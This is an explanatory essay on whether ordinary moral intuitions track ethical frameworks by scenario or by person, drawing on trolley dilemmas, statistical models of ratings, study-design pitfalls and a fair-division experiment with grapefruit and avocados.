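# Does the ethical framework behind ordinary moral judgments depend on the scenario or on the person?

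## The claim and the frameworks it compares

Moral psychology is the study of how people judge right and wrong. In much of this work, researchers use terms from moral philosophy. They describe a choice, ask people whether the act is acceptable, and compare the answers with what an ethical theory implies. A lay intuition is the judgment that someone without philosophical training makes about a described case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* uses a broader term, "common-sense morality", which also includes the principles people hold before they do any theorizing. A framework is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. The framework that best predicts lay intuitions may depend on the case, the person, or both.

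Suppose a researcher asks a woman whether she may push a man off a footbridge, to his death, if his body will stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. She says no. The researcher also asks whether a charity with a fixed budget should spend it where it will help the most people, and she says yes. She seems to disregard the numbers in the first case and to care about little else in the second. Perhaps she has two frameworks, and the problem determines which one she uses. Perhaps she has a single framework, more complicated than its textbook summary, that yields both answers. Or perhaps she has no framework, and her answers come from a strong aversion to pushing people and a habit of thinking about budgets, neither of which matches any philosopher's theory.

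The claim at issue is that the framework that best predicts ordinary people's intuitions changes mainly with the type of problem, and changes in the same direction for most people. This is a general form of the two-framework reading.

### Four frameworks

Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences, or on the consequences of something related to it, such as a general rule. The best-known version is utilitarianism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides into eleven claims, including that pleasure is the only good and that only the total amount of good matters. A philosopher can reject several of these claims and still be a consequentialist.

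A deontologist judges an act by whether it conforms to a moral norm, such as a duty not to kill or a right against being used as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes familiar versions of this view in which some acts are wrong no matter how good their results are.

A contractualist asks what the people concerned could accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's formulation, in which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, so many people's small complaints cannot together outweigh one person's large one.

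A virtue ethicist judges an act by the character it expresses, or by what a person of good character would do. The other schools have accounts of virtue too, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) reserves the term "virtue ethics" for theories that treat virtue as basic. Compost Collective's textbook chapter *Moral Theories* (2025) notes that virtue ethics offers guidance on how to live but not necessarily on what to do in a given dilemma, which makes it the hardest of the four frameworks to score against survey answers.

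The frameworks often agree. If someone plainly needs help, a utilitarian will point to the welfare gained, a deontologist to a rule such as the golden rule, and a virtue ethicist to the kindness of helping. A respondent who says "help" reveals almost nothing about her framework, so researchers need cases in which the frameworks lead to different judgments.

*The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) presents a scenario in which each framework matches a different choice. A rich stranger offers Hank $1 million to paint his neighbor's house blue, but the neighbor is away and Hank cannot reach him. Hank can take the money and give some to the neighbor (contractualism), take it and donate it to charity (consequentialism), refuse (deontology), or take it and keep it all, which is meant to conflict with all three frameworks. Among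 the 48 people who read this version, sharing with the neighbor was the favorite answer by a clear margin.

That result seems to support contractualism, though a control condition weakens the support a little. In the control, someone else's mistake turns the neighbor's house blue, and a stranger happens to give Hank $1 million with no strings attached. The neighbor has no stake in any decision of Hank's, yet people chose to give the neighbor money about as often as in the original version. They now gave roughly enough to repaint the house, whereas many had split the million evenly in the original. The choice to share could therefore come from sympathy alone, so the contractualist reading depends heavily on the amounts.

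### Prediction and reasoning

When researchers in this area write that a framework "explains" people's answers, they usually mean that it predicts them. Framework fit is how well a framework's implied verdicts predict people's actual verdicts, compared with rival frameworks. Because this measure is relative, the best-fitting framework can still predict poorly. If consequentialism predicted 55% of a woman's yes-or-no answers and its rivals predicted 50%, it would fit best but do only slightly better than chance, and "none" would describe her better than "consequentialist".

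A framework can fit people's judgments well even if nobody reasons by it. Moral philosophers draw a similar distinction between a criterion of rightness, which states the conditions under which acts are right, and a decision procedure, which gives the steps for working out what to do. Suikkanen's *Ethical Theories as Methods of Ethics* traces the debate over whether ethical theories are criteria or procedures back to the 1730s. Consequentialists have warned against calculating outcomes before every choice, because it takes a lot of effort and often gives poor results. A person who follows habits that tend to turn out well, without calculating outcomes, could closely match consequentialist verdicts. Another person could talk in utilitarian terms but give the answers a deontologist would.

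Verdicts alone don't show how people reasoned, so Levine and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 24 people read the blue-house story and answered open questions. Asked at the start what Hank should do and why, 74% said he should accept, and 61% of those brought up a payment to the neighbor without any prompt. Nobody mentioned charity at any point, while 43% mentioned property rights. The researchers conjecture that people imagined negotiating with the absent neighbor. The opening answers are the best support for this, because a later question told people to imagine the conversation. Even so, an unprompted mention of payment shows what someone would propose, and we still have to infer how they arrived at it. The percentages are also rough because the sample was only 24 people.

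### A new verdict need not mean a new framework

Any single ethical framework gives different verdicts in different cases, so if a person says yes in one case and no in another, that does not by itself show how many frameworks she has.

The standard illustration compares the footbridge case with one in which a bystander can pull a switch to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) explains how consequentialists and deontologists judge the two cases. The number of deaths is the same in both, so a consequentialist intervenes in both. A deontologist can allow the switch and forbid the push, because pushing a man to his death violates a principle that diverting a trolley does not. People are much more willing to pull the switch than to push the man. Someone who would pull the switch but not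 push the man gives different verdicts in the two cases, but both verdicts are consistent with deontology.

Raising the stakes can have the same effect. A "threshold" deontologist holds that a duty binds until following it would be disastrous enough, and that consequences then determine what is right. She may refuse to torture one innocent person to save two others but agree to do so to save a thousand, without changing her view.

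The woman with the charity may be in this position. Many deontologists who forbid the push would still save the larger group when the choice is only whom to save, although some would flip a coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology describes one way of combining the two theories, which lets consequences decide wherever no special duty or permission applies. Spending a charity's budget well ordinarily breaks no duty, so a deontologist of this kind would give both of the woman's answers. A contractualist might too. Scanlon discusses a similar pair of verdicts, in which a doctor may give a scarce drug to five patients rather than to one, but may not withhold it from the one in order to transplant his organs into the five. His theory allows a principle on which saving others does not justify killing. It is harder to explain how a contractualist who refuses to add up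 complaints can favor the five, and philosophers still argue about it.

Even a consequentialist can forbid the push by ranking outcomes from the agent's own standpoint, as Suikkanen describes defenders of the theory doing. For Ann, the outcome in which she kills one bystander is worse than the one in which Ben kills five, because she would be the killer. Suikkanen argues that consequentialism and contractualism can each be adjusted in this way to match any plausible set of verdicts.

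If he is right, asking which framework fits best is pointless until someone specifies which version of each to compare. Levine and colleagues concede in a footnote that modified forms of consequentialism and deontology could also capture the blue-house answers, so they compare "core" versions. This is a sensible remedy, but it means their result counts only against simple consequentialism and simple deontology, not the sophisticated forms. Researchers also have to choose the versions before they see the answers, because anyone who can add exceptions afterwards can make any framework fit best.

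Whether the woman has two simple frameworks or one complicated one may then depend partly on how we describe her judgments. "Deontology for bridges, consequentialism for budgets" and "deontology, with consequences deciding where no duty applies" can predict exactly the same answers from her. The three hypotheses concern whether other people share her pattern, and choosing between these descriptions cannot settle that.

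### Three hypotheses

F(p, s) is the framework that best predicts person p's verdicts on problems of type s, chosen from a fixed list of frameworks in their core versions. Finding F takes several cases of each type, because a single verdict usually fits more than one framework.

Under **scenario-dependence**, the framework F changes with the scenario s, and for most people it changes in the same direction. Core deontology will best predict the answers of the woman and most other respondents on problems like the footbridge, and core consequentialism will best predict them on problems like the charity. A researcher who knows only the type of problem can choose the framework that best predicts the woman's answers about as well as one who has studied her earlier answers.

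Under **respondent-dependence**, F changes with p, and each person uses the same framework for every type of problem. The woman brings one framework to both questions, probably a deontology that lets consequences decide where no duty applies. A man who would push brings consequentialism to both. The two agree about the charity, but they should disagree again once a duty is involved. Suppose the charity has promised its money to one village and could now help more people elsewhere. She will want it to keep the promise. To him, the broken promise matters only for its effects, such as the villagers' distress and the loss of trust, so he will want the charity to break it if the gain elsewhere is large enough.

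In a **person-by-scenario interaction**, F changes with s for many people, but in different ways. The woman moves from deontology on the bridge to consequentialism with the charity, while the man, who would push but would hold the charity to its promise, moves in the opposite direction. The framework then depends on the person and the problem together. Opposite shifts can cancel out in an average, so a population of people who switch frameworks can look like one in which nobody does.

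These are pure cases, and real data could contain some of each. How to measure the shares is a statistical question.

The promise to the village exposes a weak point in the scenario hypothesis. If the woman insists on the promise, a defender of the hypothesis can reply that the promise makes this a different type of problem, which calls for deontology. That reply may be correct, but if it is made after the fact, it protects the hypothesis just as an added exception protects a framework. Researchers therefore also have to define the types of problem in advance.

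Wording makes this harder. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites earlier work on human subjects which found that vivid descriptions of direct harm increased deontological responses, while descriptions that stressed the victims' suffering increased utilitarian ones. If changing a few adjectives can shift people's judgments as much as switching from the bridge scenario to the budget scenario, then "type of problem" is the wrong unit, and what looks like a response to the problem is partly a response to its wording.

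### What machine ethics needs to know

Machine ethics is the design of systems that make or assist moral decisions. A system fitted to lay verdicts inherits their structure, whether or not its designers know what that structure is. The Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, gathered roughly forty million decisions from users in over two hundred countries. If scenario-dependence holds, these decisions cover only one type of problem, and a designer who applies the fitted model to hospital beds may be applying the wrong framework. If respondent-dependence holds, pooled answers blend people who disagree in a stable way, and designers must decide whose values the system should follow, a question that LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, want them to ask openly. If scenario and respondent interact,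 designers need to know both who is judging and what is being judged. Language models may also learn this structure without anyone intending it. *MoReBench* (2025), which tests how well models reason within five named ethical theories, reports the best results for utilitarianism and deontology, and suggests that one possible cause is the preferences and reasons that developers collect from people for training. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that, across more than 600 trolley problems, advanced models gave more deontological reasons in balanced scenarios and more consequentialist ones in imbalanced scenarios, a pattern they could have learned from people only if people show it too.

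## How data can separate the scenario from the person

Suppose a researcher gives problem A to one group of people and problem B to another group from the same population. In the first group 70% follow some rule, such as keeping a promise whatever the consequences, and in the second only 30% do. The problem clearly affects the average, but it is much less certain how many people would change their approach if they faced both problems.

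If x% of people would follow the rule in both A and B, then (70 − x)% would follow it only in A and (30 − x)% only in B, so (100 − 2x)% would switch. Only 30% follow the rule in B, so x must be between 0 and 30. This means that between 40% and 100% of people would have to switch. If 40% switch, then 30% always follow the rule, 30% never do, and the other 40% drop it when they move from A to B. If everyone switches, 70% drop the rule and 30% take it up.

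Equal percentages are just as ambiguous. If 70% of people follow the rule in each problem, the percentage who follow it in both, x, must be between 40 and 70. The percentage who switch is 140 − 2x, so it could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. A researcher who saw 70% twice might conclude that the problem makes no difference, even if 30% of people had dropped the rule and another 30% had taken it up.

In *Are you an exception to your favorite decision theory?*, Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang apply the same arithmetic to a famous result about gambles. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between A and B and another between C and D. Anyone who maximizes expected utility must choose either A and C or B and D, yet 82% chose B and 83% chose C. Taken at face value, these figures imply that between 65% and 99% of people violated expected utility, which is a majority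 even at the lower end. For another pair of problems, with majorities of 78% and 67%, the range is 45% to 89%, so the averages alone don't guarantee that most people show the effect.

Closing the gap requires a crossed design, in which every respondent judges every scenario. *Are you an exception* concerns risky choice, but its complaint applies more widely. *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data* observes that psychologists too often measure groups in order to theorize about individuals. A crossed design has a drawback, because a respondent who has just refused to push the man off the bridge may answer the next question to seem consistent. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) note in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that the usual statistical models assume no such carryover, so researchers need to vary the order of the scenarios and check whether it affects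 the answers.

Crossed data also show rank-order consistency, which means that people who accept an act more than others do in one scenario also accept it more than others do in another. This consistency doesn't prove respondent-dependence, because people's answers to two problems can be highly correlated even when there is a large shift from one problem to the other. In the 70% and 30% example, if exactly 40% switch, everyone who follows the rule in B also follows it in A. The order of people is then as consistent as those percentages allow, even though 40% of the population have changed their approach in the same direction.

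### The parts of a rating

Suppose the woman and the man from the earlier examples rate two acts from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable): pushing the stranger off the footbridge and spending the charity's budget where it helps the most people.

| | Push | Charity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Man | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Average | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |

Her rating of 1 for the push is 3.5 points below the overall mean of 4.5. One point of that gap reflects her general severity, because her average rating is one point below the mean. Another 1.5 points come from the push, which both people rate lower than the charity. Together, these two effects predict a rating of 2, which is still one point higher than the rating she gave.

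In general, person p's rating of scenario i on occasion r is

Y(p, i, r) = m + a(p) + b(i) + c(p, i) + e(p, i, r).

Here m is the overall mean, a(p) is how lenient the person is on average, and b(i) is how acceptable people find the act in scenario i on average. The interaction c(p, i) is this person's particular response to this scenario, and e is noise, such as a misreading or a passing mood. *Sense of Personal Control Intensifies Moral Judgments of Others' Actions* gives a reason to include both a and b. Some people give more intense judgments than others whatever the scenario, and scenarios about eating a dog or committing incest drew far more extreme judgments than the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug for his dying wife.

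One rating per person per scenario is not enough to separate c from e. The woman's extra point could come from a lasting aversion to pushing people, or she could have clicked the wrong button. Any split of that point between the two fits the table equally well. Judd and colleagues, who set out the full model, state that the interaction still contributes to the variation in the answers, but an analyst cannot separate it from error without repeated observations.

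Asking her again helps show whether the extra point is interaction or noise. If she gives the push another 1, the extra point looks like a stable part of how she judges that scenario. If she gives it a 3, her two answers average 2, as the other parts of the model predicted, and the extra point looks like noise. To estimate the noise across a sample, a researcher subtracts each person's second answer to a scenario from the first. This cancels m, a, b and c, leaving the difference between two errors. If the errors are independent and equally variable, that difference has twice the variance of a single error, so halving its variance gives the noise variance. Any other variance in the answers that remains after removing the person and scenario averages is interaction.

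The method relies on people answering afresh each time. If a respondent remembers her first answer and repeats it, she also repeats any random error in it, and the analysis will count that error as a stable interaction. If she has changed her mind for good reasons, the analysis will count her new view as noise. Waiting days or weeks between rounds reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

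*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy and Instability* used repeated questions on prominent American political issues to separate people's stable preferences from unstable answers. On average, a single ideological dimension accounted for about one-seventh of the variation in opinion, stable but idiosyncratic preferences for about three-sevenths, and unstable answers for the remaining three-sevenths. Asking each question once would have shown that ideology left six-sevenths unexplained, but not how much of that was personal conviction and how much was noise. The share for ideology also doubled when the analysis allowed a second dimension. How much a political outlook or an ethical framework explains therefore depends on how complex it is allowed to be.

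The share of variance that a study assigns to the scenario can include more than the scenario's own effect. *Deciphering moral intuition* reports, for one experiment, that the "vignette level" accounts for 98.1% of the variance in people's ratings. If a model separates out only each respondent's average, the vignette level includes all the remaining variance, including noise and the interaction between person and scenario. The figure would then mean that respondents hardly differed in general leniency, which is a much weaker finding than that the scenario matters more than the person.

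### From verdicts to weights

Moral ratings measure verdicts, and a single framework gives different verdicts in different scenarios. Even a perfect division of the variance in ratings between scenario and person therefore cannot show which of them the framework depends on. In a population of identical utilitarians, for example, the scenario would account for all the variance apart from noise, even though nobody changed framework.

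A person-by-scenario interaction is equally easy to misread, because differences between people's frameworks can produce one in their verdicts. In the table of ratings, the woman and the man agree about the charity but differ by four points about the push, so the decomposition shows an interaction. Yet each of them may hold a single framework, and their frameworks may give different verdicts only where a duty is at stake.

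A model that addresses frameworks has to describe what people respond to in a case. Let C(i) be how much better things turn out in scenario i if the agent acts, and let D(i) be how serious a breach of duty the act involves. A simple model of the rating is then

Y(p, i) = k(p, s) + w_C(p, s) × C(i) − w_D(p, s) × D(i) + noise,

where s is the type of problem to which scenario i belongs and k is a baseline. The weight w_C is how far one more unit of good results raises the rating, and w_D is how far one more unit of wrongdoing lowers it. For a core consequentialist w_D is zero. For a core deontologist facing a duty, w_C is zero. Most people will fall somewhere between.

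Both weights can vary, and each divides in the way the ratings did:

w(p, s) = average weight + person's part + problem type's part + person-by-type part.

Most of the variation lies in the problem type's part if scenario-dependence is right, in the person's part if respondent-dependence is right, and in the last part if there is a person-by-scenario interaction. Statisticians call weights that vary from person to person "random slopes". In Judd and colleagues' basic example, the slope is the difference between two experimental conditions, and its variance measures how much that difference varies across participants. Here, each slope is the weight a person gives to a moral consideration.

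Pieces of this model already exist. The experiment in *Deciphering moral intuition* varied whether a husband had been loyal to his wife, whether he told her the truth about a doctor's diagnosis, and whether he turned out to be healthy. Each change affected ratings separately. Honesty had the largest effect, followed by loyalty and then the outcome. These effects are average weights on a deed, an agent's character and a consequence, respectively. Virtue ethicists care about character, but C and D leave it out.

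*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) goes further and uses answers from the Moral Machine to estimate a separate set of weights for every respondent. It treats each person's weights as a draw from a normal distribution around their group's average, and the spread of that distribution measures how much members of the group differ. This lets researchers estimate weights for people who answered few questions by also using everyone else's answers. The model has no separate term for the type of problem, and the Moral Machine contains only one type anyway. The model also assumes that weights are normally distributed, so if a group contained two opposed camps, it would place the average between them, where nobody's weights lie.

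Weights may also vary within a single type of problem. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) found such a case in the Moral Machine answers. Rational choice models treated certain pairs of dilemmas about old and young pedestrians as equivalent, but participants did not when the side with children was crossing illegally. The importance of age apparently depended on who was breaking the law. It seems more natural to say that people have one rule in which age and lawfulness interact, which researchers can model by adding a term for the combination, but a believer in scenario-dependence could call legal and illegal crossings two types of problem. Researchers have to choose between these descriptions in advance.

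### One rule that looks like two

The weights matter because the more common measure, the share of variance that a consideration explains, can change when nobody's rule does.

Suppose everyone judges every scenario by the same rule, rating = C − D, where C is how good the consequences are and D is how serious the breach of duty is. Both have a weight of 1. In problems of type A, consequences have a standard deviation of 2 across scenarios, and the seriousness of the breach has a standard deviation of 1. If the two are uncorrelated, the variance of the ratings is 2² + 1² = 5, and consequences contribute 4 of that 5, or 80%. In problems of type B, the standard deviations are 1 for consequences and 2 for the breach. The ratings still have a variance of 5, but consequences contribute only 1, or 20%.

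If a researcher fits core consequentialism and core deontology to these data, consequentialism will predict every respondent's judgments far better on type A problems, while deontology will do so on type B. By the definition of F(p, s), the best-fitting framework has changed with the type of problem, in the same direction for everyone. This is the pattern that scenario-dependence predicts, and it comes entirely from the researcher's choice of scenarios.

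More generally, when the considerations are uncorrelated, the share for consequences is

w_C² × var(C) / [w_C² × var(C) + w_D² × var(D)].

Weight and spread enter this formula in the same way, so a consideration's share can be larger because of either one. Standardized regression coefficients have the same problem because they multiply each consideration's weight by its spread.

The charity question is the extreme case. An ordinary budget decision breaks no duty, so D does not vary, and consequences account for all the explainable variation in answers, even for the strictest deontologist. The woman's answers about budgets can show how much weight she gives to duty only if some of the budgets would break a promise.

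Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the unstandardized weights, which equal 1 in both types in the example. They can also choose scenarios so that C and D have the same spread in every type and are uncorrelated. If the worst acts in a set of dilemmas also save the most lives, researchers can't cleanly attribute the variation in judgments that both considerations explain to either one. When the correlation is high enough, estimates of the weights also become very unreliable.

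Both remedies require a common unit, because a weight per life saved can't be compared with a weight per dollar saved. Finding that unit is harder than the statistics. Researchers can ask a separate group to rate how good each outcome is and how serious each breach is, using one scale for all problems. But raters may adjust the scale to the problems they are shown, so that the worst broken promise among budget problems gets the same score as a killing among trolley problems. Mixing all the scenarios together when collecting ratings should help, but it doesn't guarantee that a score means the same thing in every scenario.

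Even when the units are right, a rule with a threshold can look like a change in weights. A threshold deontologist who ignores consequences until a thousand lives are at stake will show a w_C of zero in a set of small emergencies and a large w_C in a set of catastrophes. She applies the same rule in both sets, but a linear model cannot describe it. The only way to guard against this is to make the stakes in the two scenario types overlap and compare her answers within that overlap.

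The question and the answer format also have to stay constant. In *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024) gave some participants a full story and others only the questions. The story didn't change how appropriate people thought the sacrifice was, but it made them more willing to say they would carry it out. A researcher who asked "is it acceptable?" about one type of problem and "would you do it?" about another could therefore mistake a difference between the questions for a change of framework. Research on faces suggests that the response scale matters too. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* found that yes-or-no answers increased the part of the variance that observers share. It also found that shared perceptions dominated judgments of masculinity, while personal differences dominated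 judgments of trustworthiness. Moral judgments may behave differently from judgments of faces, but using the same question and response scale throughout avoids the risk.

### Choosing the scenarios

Scenarios on which the frameworks agree cannot show which one a person follows, but they are useful as controls. *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition* (Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo, 2020) examines the process dissociation procedure, a scoring method that combines these scenarios with ones on which the frameworks disagree. Utilitarianism and deontology both forbid the harm in a congruent dilemma, while in an incongruent dilemma utilitarianism permits it and deontology forbids it. A respondent who accepts every harm would look strongly utilitarian on the incongruent dilemmas alone, but the congruent dilemmas show that this person also accepts harms that utilitarianism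 forbids.

The procedure gives each person two scores:

U = (share of congruent harms rejected) − (share of incongruent harms rejected)

D = (share of incongruent harms rejected) / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects 90% of the congruent harms and 50% of the incongruent ones gets a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. A respondent who accepts every harm gets zero on both.

Kunnari and colleagues doubt that these scores measure individuals well. The formulas give every incongruent dilemma equal weight, though the dilemmas range from whether a driver who can't stop should avoid an old woman or a young mother and her child to whether to kill the young Hitler to prevent the Second World War. In a sample of 1,010 people, both scores had low reliability. Some correlations between scores that others had cited as support for the method also appeared in randomly generated answers, because one formula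 includes the result of the other. Any study of frameworks could easily check for this problem by first running its planned analysis on random answers.

Low reliability makes the ethical framework seem to depend less on the person than it does. Random error multiplies the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If each person gave consequences the same weight in two types of problem, but a study measured that weight with a reliability of 0.4 in each, the observed correlation would be only 0.4. A reader who overlooked the measurement error would conclude that people mostly change framework between the two types.

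The number of scenarios also matters. The footbridge is one of many problems about killing one person to save several, and a claim about that type of problem concerns all of them. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), an earlier paper by the three statisticians who set out the full model of ratings, argues that researchers should treat their materials as a sample, just as they treat their participants, and shows that ignoring variation among stimuli produces substantial bias. According to the later review by Judd and colleagues, the usual result is false positives, effects that look significant but fail to replicate with different words, faces or therapists.

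More participants cannot make up for too few scenarios. Suppose the average ratings of scenarios within each type have a standard deviation of one point, and a study uses three scenarios of each type. The difference between the two type averages then has a standard error of at least √(1/3 + 1/3), or about 0.8 points, even with a million respondents. With thirty scenarios of each type, the minimum falls to about 0.26. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains that in crossed designs, statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) typically approaches a maximum below 100% as the number of participants grows. That maximum may be low if the stimuli are few or too varied.

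Carron and colleagues' study had 334 participants, slightly more than the 328 their power calculation required. It used three dilemmas, all of which involved killing one stranger by physical contact to save five others. Such similar dilemmas are suitable for comparing judgments of the same dilemma with and without a story, but they would be a weak basis for saying how people judge sacrifices in general.

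Simonsohn (2025), in the post *Stimulus Plots*, argues that five to ten scenarios, rather than dozens, can be more than enough in many situations if researchers choose them carefully, and that the consistency of results across scenarios matters more than the average. He reanalyzed an experiment on whether it is more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing if the wrongdoing was intentional. Across 20 pairs of stories, the averages differed clearly (2.55 against 3.20), but nearly half the pairs did not show the effect when plotted separately. The largest difference came from a pair about a man who had cut himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that respondents who approved of telling others about the deliberate injury wanted to get him help. The paper behind the post, *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, adds that researchers usually choose stimuli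 unsystematically, which makes such confounds more likely, and then average over the stimuli, which hides the problem.

On the question of frameworks, the two camps are less opposed than they sound. The claim that people become consequentialists when they allocate budgets extends to budget problems that nobody has written yet, so testing it requires a sample of reasonable size and a stated procedure for drawing it. But plotting the results for every scenario is the best way to check whether "budget problems" is a real category. If people judge half of them the way they judge trolley problems, the researcher drew the boundary in the wrong place.

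### Predicting one person at a time

A model with separate weights for every person and every type of problem will always fit the data it is fitted to at least as well as a simpler one, because it has more weights to adjust. To find out whether the extra weights reflect real differences, researchers can fit the model to some of the answers and check how well it predicts the rest.

Suppose the researcher sets aside some of the woman's answers to budget problems. The researcher can predict them from other people's average weights on budget problems, from her own weights on trolley problems, or from her own weights on the remaining budget problems. If the type of problem determines the framework, other people's budget weights will predict her answers about as well as her own budget weights do. If she uses the same framework for every type of problem, her trolley weights will predict them about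 as well as her budget weights do. If only her own budget weights predict them well, her framework depends on the combination of person and problem type.

No forecast can be perfect, because people are not perfectly consistent. If the woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, her answers on two occasions will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and the best possible forecast will be right 90% of the time. A model that predicts 88% of her answers correctly is only two percentage points below that limit. Test-retest reliability, the agreement between a person's answers to the same question on two occasions, is therefore the standard for judging all three forecasts.

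The forecasts also have to be about individuals, because an average may describe nobody in the population. If half of a population weighs only consequences (w_C = 2, w_D = 0) and the other half only duties (w_C = 0, w_D = 2), the average weights are equal, but nobody weighs both equally. Regenwetter and colleagues found a similar problem in the evidence for prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. Kahneman and Tversky had supported the theory with a series of effects that each appeared in a majority of answers. Regenwetter and colleagues counted twelve effects and showed that, even on generous assumptions about how common each one is, it is mathematically possible that nobody displays all twelve. People who display all twelve may still be common, but the percentages can't establish that.

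An association in a whole population can even reverse within the subgroups that make it up. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, argue that this is most likely when researchers draw conclusions about individuals from data about groups. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* warns against pooling data with another example, the Marquis de Condorcet's paradox of voting. Three people can each rank three options consistently while the majority prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A researcher who looked only at majority verdicts would infer an inconsistent framework that none of the three people holds.

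Fitting a model to each person takes many judgments. An ideal study might define two types of problem in advance and draw 20 scenarios of each, with consequences and duties uncorrelated and equally varied in both types. If respondents judged every scenario twice, on separate occasions, each would make 80 judgments, which is demanding but possible over a few sessions. With such data, the hypotheses imply different results for people's weights and for which forecasts succeed. The comparison should also include a single rule shared by everyone, because in a badly designed study such a rule can look like scenario-dependence.

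| Hypothesis | Weights on consequences and duties | Forecast from other people, same type | Forecast from same person, other type | Forecast from same person, same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared rule | Same for everyone in both types | Good | Good | Good |
| Scenario-dependence | Change between types, for most people in the same direction | Good | Poor | Good |
| Respondent-dependence | Differ between people; each person's stay the same | Poor | Good | Good |
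| Person-by-scenario interaction | Change between types, in different directions for different people | Poor | Poor | Good |

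## Dividing goods fairly

Theories of distributive justice concern how people should share goods and burdens. They are easier to compare with lay intuitions than theories about killing or lying, because they yield exact amounts. A researcher can also keep the amounts in a problem fixed and change only the story around them. Many theories of fair division depend only on the amounts, so they yield the same division whatever the story. If the division people favor changes with the story, no theory of that kind can be the best fit for every version.

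Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, tried this with applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. Most respondents found a single division problem at the end of the entrance examination and had five minutes to mark the fairest of the listed answers.

### Twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados

Jones and Smith are to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, and they can't trade afterwards. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of "vitamin F" from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith's body gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado. Both men value the fruit only for the vitamin and want as much of it as possible.

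A utilitarian maximizes the total, so she gives Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados. Jones gets 1,200 milligrams and Smith gets 600. Maximin, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, requires making the worse-off person as well off as possible, so Smith gets four of the grapefruit as well as all the avocados, and each man ends up with 800 milligrams. Giving each man half of each fruit also gives them equal amounts, but only 600 milligrams each, because Jones's avocados go to waste.

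Other theories base the division on what the two men would arrange for themselves. If each started with half of everything and traded at market prices, Jones would swap his six avocados for Smith's six grapefruit, producing the utilitarian division. If they bargained from the same starting point, they would share the gains from the swap, so Jones would get nine grapefruit and Smith everything else. If Smith first took the avocados, which only he can use, and they then bargained over the grapefruit, each would get six grapefruit.

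The taste story does not involve the vitamin. Jones will pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith likes both and will pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. In the belief story, Jones believes that a grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of the vitamin and an avocado none. Smith believes that each contains 50, and nobody knows the true figures. People's answers differ across the three stories even though the numbers are the same.

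| Division | Who would recommend it | Need (163 people) | Taste (122) | Belief (145) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each fruit to each man | Someone who ignores the differences between them | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| Jones 6 grapefruit, Smith the rest | Bargainers, once Smith has the avocados | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Jones 8 grapefruit, Smith the rest | Maximin theorists | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| Jones 9 grapefruit, Smith the rest | Bargainers who start from equal halves | 8% | 24% | 4% |
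| Jones 12 grapefruit, Smith the avocados | Utilitarians; traders who start from equal halves | 2% | 35% | 7% |

Maximin fits the need story best by a wide margin. In the taste story, the utilitarian division is the most popular, but only 35% of respondents chose it. In the belief story, about half the respondents gave each man 800 milligrams by his own estimate, and a third split both fruits evenly. Maximin can account for either answer. It gives Jones eight grapefruit if we count the vitamin the men believe they are getting, and it splits the fruit evenly if we count what they really get, since the true content is the same for both men.

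The comparison between need and taste is more informative than the one between the two trolley cases, where a single theory can imply both verdicts. None of the nine theories of division that Yaari and Bar-Hillel compared can imply different divisions for need and taste, because the numbers are identical. The answer sheet may exaggerate the difference, though. In the need story, it listed the vitamins each man would get under each division, so respondents could easily see which one gave both men 800. The taste story has no vitamins to list.

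### When the numbers change

Yaari and Bar-Hillel also tested versions in which Smith absorbs less of the vitamin. If he gets only 20 milligrams from each fruit, the maximin division gives him eight grapefruit and all the avocados, so that each man gets 400 milligrams. Again, 82% of respondents chose this division. If he gets only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, he needs ten grapefruit for both men to get about 200 milligrams, and support for the maximin division fell to 38%.

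Compared with the utilitarian division, equalizing vitamins loses 200 of a possible 1,800 milligrams in the original problem, 640 of 1,440 in the next, and about 909 of 1,309 in the last. Yet only 12% of the last group chose the utilitarian division, while 27% gave Smith the avocados and split the grapefruit evenly. Someone who equalizes vitamins until the loss becomes too large, and then compromises, could give the popular answer in all three problems, so the change in answers doesn't require a change of framework.

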